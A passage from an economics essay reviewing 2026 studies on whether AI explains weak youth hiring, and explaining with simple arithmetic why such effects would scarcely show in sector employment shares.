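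A second Statistics Canada study followed in November 2026, which MoneySense reported under the headline *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. The Canadian research centre CSLS (2026) found that the weakness was concentrated among teenagers, whose unemployment rate passed 20% by the middle of 2026. This also suggests that AI is not to blame, because teenagers mostly work in shops and restaurants, where generative AI can do little of the work.

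The Bank of Canada found that the risk of unemployment had nonetheless risen more in exposed occupations, because unemployed people in those occupations had more trouble finding work. Separation rates in exposed and unexposed jobs stayed about equal. But this comparison starts in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so it may include the same pandemic swings as the American data. A general hiring slump and a smaller effect of AI on office jobs could also be happening at the same time, and a study designed to find a large drop across all young people would have difficulty detecting the AI effect.

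Nearly all the studies agree that hiring has changed more than dismissals. CSLS attributes more than 89% of the recent rise in Canadian youth unemployment to weak hiring. An Irish government report reached the same conclusion about AI's effects so far, according to Gizmodo's *AI is starting to show an impact in early career jobs*. This agreement is weaker evidence about AI than it seems, because employers worried about trade or interest rates also stop hiring before they dismiss anyone.

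Some evidence links AI to more jobs. The Banque de France (2026) reported in May that, in a survey of euro-area firms, manufacturers and service firms that used AI more intensively tended to expect faster employment growth. There was no clear pattern in construction or trade. The survey measured expectations rather than actual employment, and firms that expect to grow may invest more in everything, as growing industries did with robots. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because firms have used the technology too little and for too short a time.

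### Why the effects would hardly appear in sector shares

None of these studies relies on the employment shares of agriculture, industry and services, which can miss the effects of AI within services. If AI replaces an insurance clerk who then finds work in a care home, the shares do not change because both jobs are in services, whereas a welder who is replaced by a factory robot and finds work in a care home moves from industry to services.

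If the clerk finds no work at all, the services share of employment falls, but only slightly. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than 10% of the ADP sample, and 57% of them were in the two groups most exposed to AI, so these exposed young workers make up at most 5.7% of the sample. If their employment had grown by 10% instead of falling by 11%, the sample would have about 1.2% more jobs. In an economy with 80% of its workers in services, losing that proportion of jobs, all of them in services, would lower the services share to 79.8%, a fall of 0.2 percentage points in three and a half years. Industry's share of US employment has varied by almost a full point since 2011, so a change that small would be impossible to pick out. Country panels that link sector shares to AI patents or publications would miss it too.

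A slowdown in hiring also takes a very long time to affect total employment. Suppose employers in an occupation hire 25 people a year at age 22, and everyone stays through age 65. The occupation has 1,100 workers, 100 of them aged 22 to 25. Employers then cut hiring to 20 a year and dismiss nobody. After four years, the number of young workers has fallen by 20% but the total by only 1.8%, and it takes 44 years for the total to fall by 20%. In practice, people change jobs far more often, which speeds up the process, but the youngest workers are still affected long before the occupation as a whole.

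AI could eventually shift employment shares between sectors if it raised productivity faster in services than in industry, reversing the usual gap. With the elasticity of substitution of 0.3 used earlier, workers would then move back towards industry over decades. Industry's share could also rise in the short run, without any new factory jobs, if service workers lost their jobs to AI and stayed unemployed.
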